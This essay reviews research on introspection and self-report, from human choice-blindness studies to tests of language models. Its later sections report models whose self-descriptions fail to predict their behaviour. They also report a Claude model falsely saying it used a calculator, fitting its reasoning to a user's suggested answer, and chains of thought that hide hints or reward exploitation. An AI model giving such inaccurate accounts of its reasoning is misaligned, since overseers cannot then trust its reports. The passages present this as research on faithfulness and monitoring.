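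Independent raters found that people's explanations for faces they had not chosen were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. So a person's confidence is almost no help in judging whether he chose the face he is describing. A few explanations came from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

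The effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them before a second taste or smell. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Defending the opposite answer

People might not care much which jam they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of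 the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were reversed.

Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one reversal. The researchers then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who didn't know what each person had originally marked. By the raters' unanimous judgement, 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. These reversals were large, averaging 4.4 points.

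Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran a similar experiment with 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While a voter filled in the questionnaire, the experimenter filled in a false one that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original, altering 6.8 answers on average. Voters corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 92 percent of voters accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. They then marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line. Their marks moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score, compared with 1.7 in a group with unaltered answers.

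The researchers also report that 48 percent of voters were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes the 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. Ten percent went from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and another 19 percent went from support to indecision.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before an Argentine presidential election and got a different result. The 56 people interviewed face to face missed 60 percent of the altered answers, but none who had a preferred candidate switched to the other. More than 3,000 people completed an online version, and the false feedback had no significant effect on how they intended to vote. Many of those interviewed said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side or that the questions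 didn't cover what mattered to them. Evidently, people can miss a reversed answer on a tax or a policy without being open to changing their whole political outlook.

### Was the avowal false?

Suppose a woman marked that surveillance should be forbidden and, two minutes later, says "I think it should be permitted, because it could stop a terrorist attack." She is wrong about what she marked, but her statement about what she thinks could still be true.

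She may still oppose surveillance and be making the best case she can for an answer she mistakes for her own, in which case her self-report is false. The Argentine results give this some support. People were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they didn't ask to change the altered ones. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people had unconsciously detected the alteration. But the online program placed every altered answer near the middle of the scale, which might by itself have made people less sure of it.

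She may instead never have had much of an opinion. In both the moral survey and the Argentine one, people were more likely to reject a reversal if they had originally marked a strong view, as we would expect if reversals succeeded mostly with weak opinions. *People confabulate with high confidence* likewise links confident false explanations to decisions that had little internal support. Yet participants in the moral survey missed about a third of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale. Hall and colleagues think if we refuse to call these opinions real, we will have to say that half of Sweden has no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

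That conclusion follows only if a person must either have an opinion or lack one. On Schwitzgebel's view of belief, the woman could be disposed to say "forbidden" when she thinks about her own e-mail and "permitted" when she thinks about bombs. Each answer would then be only partly true of her.

A third possibility is that she changed her mind while defending the answer. Her self-report would then be true by the time she finished it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that people can come to like a rejected option more within seconds of being told they chose it. The best evidence for a lasting change comes from two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), who altered participants' answers to political questions and asked about the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards.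 Participants' opinions had moved towards the false answers, and had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them to give arguments.

People are unlikely to keep up a pretence for a week, so at least some of them had probably changed their minds. Opinions that change this easily were presumably not very firm to begin with, so the last two explanations can both be right about the same person. The group averages don't rule out false avowals by other participants. But the experiments do show that someone can be mistaken about a view she expressed a few minutes ago and, because of that mistake, come to hold the opposite one. In Moran's terms, she made up her mind by considering reasons, but she would not have looked for those reasons if she had remembered her answer.

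### Interpreting oneself

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers draws a much more general conclusion from experiments like these. We work out what other people think by interpreting what they say and do. Carruthers argues that we work out what we ourselves think in the same way, with the same mental faculty, and that this faculty has no direct access to beliefs, judgements or decisions. It can use only what we perceive, feel or imagine, including the sentences we say silently to ourselves. On his account, a person is usually right about what he thinks because he has much more of this evidence about himself than anyone else has. He doesn't notice that he is interpreting because he does it quickly and unconsciously.

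On this view the shoppers were interpreting themselves, as everyone always does, and their evidence happened to mislead them. A less radical theory is that people normally know their attitudes directly and interpret themselves only when direct access fails. Carruthers replies that people who are confabulating can't tell that they are doing anything unusual. He also thinks his theory better explains the pattern of errors, because people tend to go wrong about themselves when the same evidence would mislead an observer. The study of the job applicant fits this pattern well, as does *Depolarizing American voters*, in which false feedback about survey answers made people see themselves as more open to both candidates. The paper suggests that participants were inferring their attitudes from the answers in front of them.

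These results show that people sometimes interpret themselves, but not that they always do. A person who notices no difference between remembering and inventing may still be remembering most of the time. The theory also seems to predict that an observer with the same evidence would know a person's mind as well as that person does. This is hard to test because no observer can hear another person's silent speech.

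### When people can explain their choices

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when the researcher asks. A woman multiplying 14 by 23 in her head can say each intermediate result aloud as she reaches it, because it is in her short-term memory. If the researcher waits, she may forget some steps. If he asks why she did the sum that way, she may never have attended to the reason and would then have to guess. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this kind. A shopper also could not have learned from a single choice that position mattered, which the researchers found by counting the choices of 52 people.

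*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to tell us about the process of deciding, so sceptics are wrong to fault it for missing a cause of that process, such as the position of the stockings. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a marketing department that asks customers why they bought something, because the department wants to know the cause.

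Someone who wants to defend only avowals can cite Nisbett and Wilson. They say that a person knows what she is attending to and feeling, and that nearly all psychologists and philosophers would credit her with better knowledge of her emotions, evaluations and plans than any observer has. So a shopper's mistake about why she likes the stockings does not undermine her authority about whether she likes them. This defense is weaker for the moral survey, where the attitude itself may have been in doubt.

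People may also know more about causes than Nisbett and Wilson thought. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each. The researchers worked out the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, then correlated them with the weights each person reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

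They also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. The choosers got no such bonus but still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of introspection. Carruthers could answer that the choosers had heard their own silent comments, such as "too small", and the observers had not. Either way, the choosers had information about their choices that the observers lacked.

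This doesn't overturn the older findings. The researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and size is a much more plausible reason for renting a home than position is for liking stockings. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about self-insight predicted who would do well.

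### Could an experiment discredit introspection?

*The empirical case against introspection* (Peels 2016) defends introspection against a different set of experiments, about how things look or feel. In one, Anthony Marcel asked people to report a slight brightening of a light by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". The answers often disagreed, so that on a single trial a person could signal "yes" with her eyes and "no" with her hand. Peels replies that the change was very hard to see, and that people make mistakes about anything if it is faint enough. He adds that preparing to answer in a particular way may change what a person sees, so each answer could be right about her experience. His first reply is convincing. The second is harder to accept when two answers conflict on the same trial, because the person would have to both see the change and not see it. As Marcel pointed out,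 we might then have to give up the idea of a single subject who has the experience and reports it. Peels deliberately leaves aside beliefs and motives, so even if his defence succeeded completely, it would not cover the shoppers' explanations of their choices.

Steven Duncan argues in *Could Introspection Be Unreliable* that no experiment could show introspection to be unreliable. He reasons that a psychologist knows her results only through her own conscious experience. If she can't trust her awareness of that experience, she can't trust her results, including the result that introspection is unreliable. Duncan says he has not bothered to look at the experiments because he finds this argument decisive.

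The argument resembles Morick's claim that scientists must trust some reports in order to overrule others, and it has the same weakness. The experimenter with the photographs has to trust her eyes, and perhaps her awareness of what she sees, but not anyone's account of why he chose a face. So she can discover that such accounts are often false without undermining her own evidence. Duncan accepts that introspection can be wrong, but holds that only more introspection can reveal its mistakes, because nobody else can compare a report with the private facts. In the experiment with faces, the experimenter could make that comparison because she still had the photograph the person had chosen.

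### Reports as data and reports as measurements

Daniel Dennett proposes a method for scientists to use self-reports that may be false. He calls it heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from the outside. The researcher records what a subject says, interprets it as a sincere account of how things seem to her, and takes no position on whether it is true. Dennett compares the researcher to an anthropologist who describes a people's beliefs about a forest god without sharing them. If a shopper says that she chose the stockings for their weave, the researcher records as a fact that it seems so to her, then looks for an explanation of why it does, which may or may not involve the weave.

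Validation here means checking that the researcher has understood the subject. He can ask her to clarify, look for signs that she is joking or lying, and see whether other people interpret the recording in the same way. The raters in the moral survey did roughly this when they agreed on which position a transcript supported. None of these checks shows that what the subject says about herself is correct. Peels finds it remarkable that Dennett calls introspection unreliable but gives people complete authority over how things seem to them, since how things seem is just what introspection is supposed to reveal. For a report of belief, the method shows only that the subject thinks she believes something, and even this depends on her being sincere and understanding the words.

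Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that scientists can learn more from self-reports if they treat the subject as a measuring instrument, an approach he calls self-measurement. A person who reports a mental state produces a reading of it. Researchers can use that reading without knowing exactly how she produces it, if they have good reason to think that it is accurate under similar conditions. Other people can examine the report and the tests of its accuracy, even though the state itself may be private.

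On this approach, researchers validate self-reports by showing that they are true. They vary the state being reported in a way they can check independently, then test whether the reports change with it and whether they also change when only something irrelevant does, such as the wording of the question. Morris and colleagues came close to this when they compared the weights people said they gave different factors with the weights behind their choices. They also had to validate their estimates of the weights behind the choices, so they simulated choosers with known weights and confirmed that their models could recover them.

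People seem to be fairly good at judging how much the size of a home matters to them and very bad at judging how much position influences their choices. A heterophenomenologist would record both kinds of report alike, whereas Piccinini's researcher would use the first and discard the second as unreliable. To decide whether to use a statement like "I think surveillance should be permitted", that researcher would need other evidence of whether the speaker thinks so. One obvious source is how she acts when following that belief would disadvantage her.

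## A hiring committee member says one thing and does another

In a 1998 essay, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a woman who judges that foreign degrees are of the same standard as degrees from her own country. She has good reasons for thinking so and says it sincerely. But when she helps decide whom to hire, her choices make it clear that she doesn't really believe it.

The Swedish voters who defended answers they had never given had lost track of what they had marked, but Peacocke's committee member hasn't lost track of anything. She would say the same about foreign degrees before and after the meeting, and would defend it against a colleague who disagreed. That makes her a difficult case for several accounts of self-knowledge. According to the course notes *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*, Peacocke himself wants to show that awareness of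 conscious states partly explains how people know their own beliefs. But if she goes by her conscious judgement about the degrees, she will say that she believes something she doesn't, and she will make the same mistake if she follows Byrne's rule. Byrne can't easily reply that she never accepted the premise, since she has weighed the evidence and argues from it.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a similar case. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality compelling. She argues for it often and with conviction. Yet on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. She is more surprised by a good comment when it comes from a black student, and this bias affects her grading. When she serves on a committee to hire an office manager, she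 requires more evidence of intelligence from a black applicant than from a white one. Juliet could know all this about herself and be trying to change, so she need not be deceiving herself.

### What Juliet believes

Schwitzgebel attributes to Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler the view that Juliet believes the races are equal, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler uses the word "alief" for what lies behind habits, associations and automatic reactions. A man who trembles on a high glass floor believes it will hold him, and his trembling comes from an alief. Juliet would likewise have an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. Zimmerman points to how we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be odd to call him ignorant or to argue with him about where the bin is now.

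Schwitzgebel answers that we can praise Juliet for her grasp of the research, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. He also thinks Gendler exaggerates the difference between reasoning and habit. When he starts parking in a new place, he may walk towards it the same evening without thinking. Many liberals, however, would be slow to change what they say about race even if they saw good evidence against it.

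Alief explains the man's trembling on the glass floor much better than it explains the hiring committee member's decisions. The trembling is a single narrow reaction, and Schwitzgebel agrees that the man believes the floor is solid. Peacocke's committee member presumably reads applications, compares them and gives reasons for ranking one candidate below another. This is the slow, deliberate thinking that Gendler associates with belief, and it counts against candidates with foreign degrees.

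David Hunter takes the opposite view. He thinks that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if *p* were true. A person can therefore have "alienated" beliefs that she judges to be false, as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel says he would pick this answer if he had to choose, because her students and co-workers mostly deal with her daily behaviour and only occasionally with her arguments. Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also thinks that such cases force a choice between speech and action, and argues against choosing speech.

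The problem with Hunter's answer is that Juliet would have to say something like "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but they aren't", which is close to Moore's paradox. Moran's patient could sensibly say such a thing about the boy because she had learned of her belief from her analyst. Juliet might learn of hers by looking through her old grades. But Hunter's definition covers other ways of acting and reacting besides grading, including how Juliet argues for equality, draws conclusions from it and is shocked by people who deny it.

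Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right, and he calls Juliet's state in-between belief. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. If his son wants to play games on an aeroplane, he can say that the computer is stable. If a friend wants to print her dissertation, he should say that it isn't. Anyone giving a general description has to say when it crashes. Similarly, we can tell someone choosing speakers for a debate that Juliet believes in racial equality, and tell a black student deciding whether to take her class that she doesn't.

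Darrell Rowbottom would say that Juliet's belief changes with her surroundings, so that she believes in equality on the debating platform but not in the classroom. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither setting. He adds that she could underrate a black student's essay on racial equality while fully agreeing with its conclusion. Others would say that she has both beliefs at once. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a version of this view in which an unconscious belief guides unreflective behaviour and a conscious one guides planned action. That might describe Juliet's surprise at a good comment, but ranking job applicants is planned action.

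Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion avoids attributing contradictory beliefs to a person. A belief informs a person's actions and reactions broadly, whereas an opinion affects mainly what the person says. On this view, Juliet has the opinion that the races are equal but does not believe it, and the same is true of Peacocke's committee member and her opinion about foreign degrees. This explains how each of them can be sincere and well informed and still be a poor guide to her own conduct. The distinction works less well if the opinion has some influence on what she does, as when Juliet tries to read a black student's work generously.

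### Why more evidence would not decide between them

Suppose Juliet's colleagues had a record of everything she said, thought, felt and did for a year. Gendler, Hunter, Dennett and Schwitzgebel could all accept the record and use it to make the same predictions about what she would say and how she would grade. They would still disagree about what she believes, because they have different views about which of these facts make up a belief.

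All five assumptions behind a self-report can hold for what Juliet *judges*, whereas in the conflict between the mother and the brain reader, at least one of nine assumptions had to be false. Only the step from Juliet's judgement to her belief is in doubt, and whether that step is justified depends on what a belief is. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations could say she has two. Jules Holroyd notes in *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?* that Mandelbaum, for one, holds that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs. Edouard Machery denies that implicit biases are attitudes at all.

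Evidence can still weaken an argument for one of the answers. Schwitzgebel cites a study in which Ashby Plant and colleagues reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. If automatic reactions regularly change in this way, Gendler has less reason to say that they don't respond to evidence. But she could accept this and still use "belief" only for what a person concludes on reflection.

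Schwitzgebel admits that the dispute is partly about terminology, and gives a practical reason for his choice of terms. If believing something is just sincerely judging it to be true, people who have reached the right conclusions about race can too easily think of themselves as free of racism. This worry is reasonable, but his opponents can answer it by saying that Juliet believes in equality and fails to live up to it, which is still an uncomfortable description.

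His view does suggest a good account of what people are doing when they say such things. He says that he values family over work, and means it, but he leaves home early, returns late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, the best answer seems to be "kind of". A statement like his is partly a commitment, and he has to change how he lives to make it true. How he spent the last few weekends is a better guide to how he will spend the next one than what he says he values.

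### Asking models and then watching them

Schwitzgebel had to invent Juliet, but researchers can run experiments on real language models. They can question a model thousands of times, give it tasks in the same conversation or separate ones, and measure how closely its answers match its behaviour. They can do this without first deciding what counts as a belief.

Several earlier studies found that models' answers to personality questionnaires did not predict what they did. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the choice of questionnaire might explain this. Most of these studies used the Big Five, a set of broad traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and in people the correlation between such a trait and a specific action is rarely above 0.20. Psychologists predict human behaviour better when they use the theory of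 planned behaviour and measure a person's attitudes and intentions towards one particular action. Intentions measured this way have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour. A similar questionnaire for a model might include a statement that it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, instead of a general statement about being cautious.

The researchers tested 11 models from the 2024 and 2025 generations on four tasks. The card game measured risk-taking. A sycophancy task was modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people had to choose between their own view and that of a unanimous majority. The honesty task measured how the models stated and revised their confidence in their answers, and an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test tested for stereotyped associations. Each model went through 54 conditions, which differed in the randomness of its output,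 its initial instructions and the version of the questionnaire. The researchers then checked whether its behaviour varied with its self-reports. They never told a model to be consistent or warned it that a task would follow the questions.

The first two columns of figures show the average correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

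| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. For the Big Five, only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a statistically significant correlation, and two of those went in the wrong direction. So the choice of questionnaire explains part of the earlier failure.

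It doesn't explain what happened to sycophancy when the researchers moved the task to a new conversation. The models described themselves in much the same way in both settings (a correlation of 0.59), but behaved differently once the questions and answers were no longer in the conversation. For Qwen 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaviour in the two settings was almost perfectly reversed (a correlation of −0.96). A model that has just written that it will resist pressure is continuing a text in which it resists pressure. The questions alone may have had an effect too, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. Either way, the correlation within one conversation is poor evidence of a disposition the model already had.

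The result for implicit bias more closely resembles Juliet's case. The stronger a model's stated intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were in both settings. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Someone who believed the models' reports would have been consistently wrong, though a researcher who knew the pattern could have used stronger stated intentions to predict more bias. Both the intention and the bias probably come from training.

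Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when self-reports and behaviour were collected in separate conversations. The researchers also had the models play 30 characters with different jobs and personalities. This made self-reports more consistent in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but where a model's reports had failed to predict its behaviour, they still failed. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious personality may therefore get one that reliably describes itself as cautious but acts as it did before. Kocielnik and colleagues call self-reports "conditionally diagnostic" and recommend collecting the report and the behaviour in separate conversations when the aim is to predict how a model will act in use.

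These correlations compare a model with itself in different conditions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another, which matters more to someone choosing between them. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The models answered very consistently. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies, the average correlation between these ratings and the self-reports was only 0.09.

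The raters' scores agreed moderately well with those of three other language models that acted as judges (0.51), so the raters were not simply guessing. Their ratings of guardedness were especially reliable, yet the models' own reports of guardedness correlated with them at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and ratings, though that figure is very uncertain with only 25 models. Contreras's items are about what a model tends to do in general, so Kocielnik and colleagues would not expect them to predict much. They are also closer to what an ordinary user asks to find out what a chatbot is like.

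The models' self-reports of how responsive and engaged they were agreed much better with the judge models (0.53) than with people (0.18). A developer who used other models to check a model's self-report could easily overestimate its accuracy, because the judges may share some of the model's assumptions about what a good assistant is like. A brain reader would have a similar problem if it were calibrated on parents who all deceived themselves in the same way.

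The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) offers an explanation for gaps of this kind in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*. He thinks the part of a model that talks to the user and apologises for its mistakes does not control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on Berlin's reassurances and probably believed them until hours before Germany invaded. This resembles Dennett's distinction, with the ambassador's statements as opinions and Berlin's plans as beliefs. Yudkowsky bases his view on his own experience with two recent models, not on an experiment. The results on sycophancy count against a strict version of it, because a model's statements about itself did seem to affect what it did next, at least over a short conversation, whereas Schulenburg had no such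 influence on Berlin.

### What models know about themselves

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) comes closer to testing statements of the form "I believe that *p*" than questionnaires about caution and honesty do. It asks models for facts and also whether they know them. This matters to investors, who test trading strategies on past data. If a strategy relies on a model that already knows what happened to the prices, the test is worthless. Nie used 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76 percent of them correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent. It still answered 61 percent of the ones it said it didn't know correctly, when chance would have given about 27 percent.

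People also get answers right when they think they are guessing, so this alone doesn't show that GPT-5's reports were careless. Another result is harder to excuse, because when Nie told models to answer as if on an earlier date, they dropped most of their claims to know the facts but answered just as accurately. An investor who relied on the reports would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer knew what happened after that date.

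Models are also bad at identifying which model they are. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, without the instructions that normally tell them. They correctly identified their family, but not their version or their tier, such as whether they were the small Claude Haiku or the larger Claude Opus. When asked to estimate their score on an index of general capability, Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave similar figures. Variengien found that recent models generally underestimate themselves. By contrast, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that older models were all overconfident about which tasks they could complete, although most were somewhat better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

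Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves. They barely changed their estimates, and when they did, it was mostly because they had worked out how recent their training data was and inferred that they must have been released later. Variengien suggests that models learn what they are like more from texts about earlier models than from their own performance. If so, they are like the outsiders who guessed what had influenced the readers of a job application, and their statements about their abilities are not avowals. A person's statement of her height isn't an avowal either, and if she gets it wrong, nobody thinks she has less authority about her beliefs. These errors are a reason to distrust a model's account of its abilities, but not by themselves a reason to distrust "I believe that Canberra is the capital".

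### Can a passing disposition be avowed?

An avowal states what someone believes now, so a man who changes his mind every hour can still truthfully avow his current belief. But if believing involves more than saying, something else about him must also fit what he says for as long as he believes it. Schwitzgebel allows that a forgetful driver who reads that his usual bridge is closed may fully believe it for a moment, while all his dispositions fit that belief, even though he sets off towards the bridge the next morning.

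A model's statement that it will not give in to pressure could be true in this way. On Chalmers's view of what the speaker is, output from another conversation does not count against the statement. The statement may even help create the disposition it describes, as Moran thinks a person's conclusion does. But it would commit the model only if the model then treated good reasons differently from mere pressure, and the correlations for sycophancy cannot show whether it did.

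A user can learn almost nothing about the model in general from the same statement. Even while mowing the lawn, Juliet has a settled pattern of reactions that someone who knew her well could describe. But the models' sycophancy in one conversation did not, on average, predict their sycophancy in another, so there may be no overall attitude for "I resist pressure" to describe. *The Artificial Self* gives another reason for caution. It reports that changing what an AI system takes itself to be, such as a single set of weights or a whole family of models, can alter its behaviour as much as changing its goals. Honesty is a better candidate for an overall attitude, because the models' reports and behaviour both carried over to some extent between conversations. Implicit bias carried over almost perfectly, so the models had a stable bias to report, but they reported the opposite.

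An unstable disposition can still follow a rule, as Schwitzgebel's computer does when it crashes after printing. A model could in principle report that it resists pressure if it has just promised to, but that it often gives in otherwise. Researchers could check this by running the conversation with and without the promise.

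## Claude explains how it added 36 and 59: a model's account of its own reasoning

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers traced the computation behind the answer and found that the model had used a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

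One path through the network estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and computed that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, and neither path carried a 1.

The explanation was partly right. It starts from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, which the model had apparently memorised, as many people have. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that 95 is right, and carrying the 1 would be a good answer to that. But the model gave its answer in the past tense, as an account of what it had done, and that account was false. Its error about its method is no reason to doubt that it takes 36 + 59 to be 95.

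### How the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues think that a single artificial neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, which makes neurons hard to interpret. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, they look at the texts in which it is active. They then trace an answer in four steps:

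1. They run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
2. They calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and the final output. This gives a kind of wiring diagram, which they call an attribution graph.
3. They remove the features that make little difference and group the rest by meaning.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

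Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The fourth step is essential because the diagram describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original. For addition, the researchers found that the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in unrelated texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. When they replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model seems to use the feature to work out last digits.

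Anyone who relies on the method still has to assume that the researchers labelled the features correctly and that what they left out doesn't matter. The imitation doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, and nobody can interpret the remainder. It also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. These patterns determine what information the model takes from earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they describe are successes.

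The method is therefore better at showing that a path exists than at showing that one doesn't. The evidence against carrying is weaker than the evidence for the two paths, although a model that already gets 95 from those two would have little need for a third. An advantage of the tracing over the brain reader in the case of the accused man's mother is that researchers don't have to calibrate it on what the model says about itself, so errors in those reports can't affect its results.

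### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that help. If so, it learned to explain and to calculate separately, and its explanations need not match its calculations.

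Claude also explained the sum only after answering, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought is different because the model writes it before answering. If Claude had first written out the 15, the carried 1 and the 9, it could have used those digits to get 95, and its statement that it carried the 1 might have been true.

Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that they match the computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought, and only one matched. In that one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it worked out the square root of 64. It got 8 whatever final answer the user had suggested. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of any calculation. In the other, the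 user said he had got 4 by hand. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to match it.

### Hints that change the answer

According to Anthropic, understanding a trace of even a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort. Most researchers who study chains of thought use a quicker method. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether this influence is mentioned in the chain of thought.

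Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or sample questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from two standard academic tests. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded the final answer raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such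 training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash, from the company ByteDance, to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also varied with the kind of hint:

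| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were most open about the hints that sounded most like cheating. Young also mentions an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This might reassure someone monitoring a model for misconduct, but it is less reassuring for a user who wants to know whether the model agrees with her because of her arguments or because she said she was a professor.

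The higher rates are not clear evidence of progress since 2025. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Chen's. Young suggests it was higher because the hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was looser, and the model itself may have changed between the two studies.

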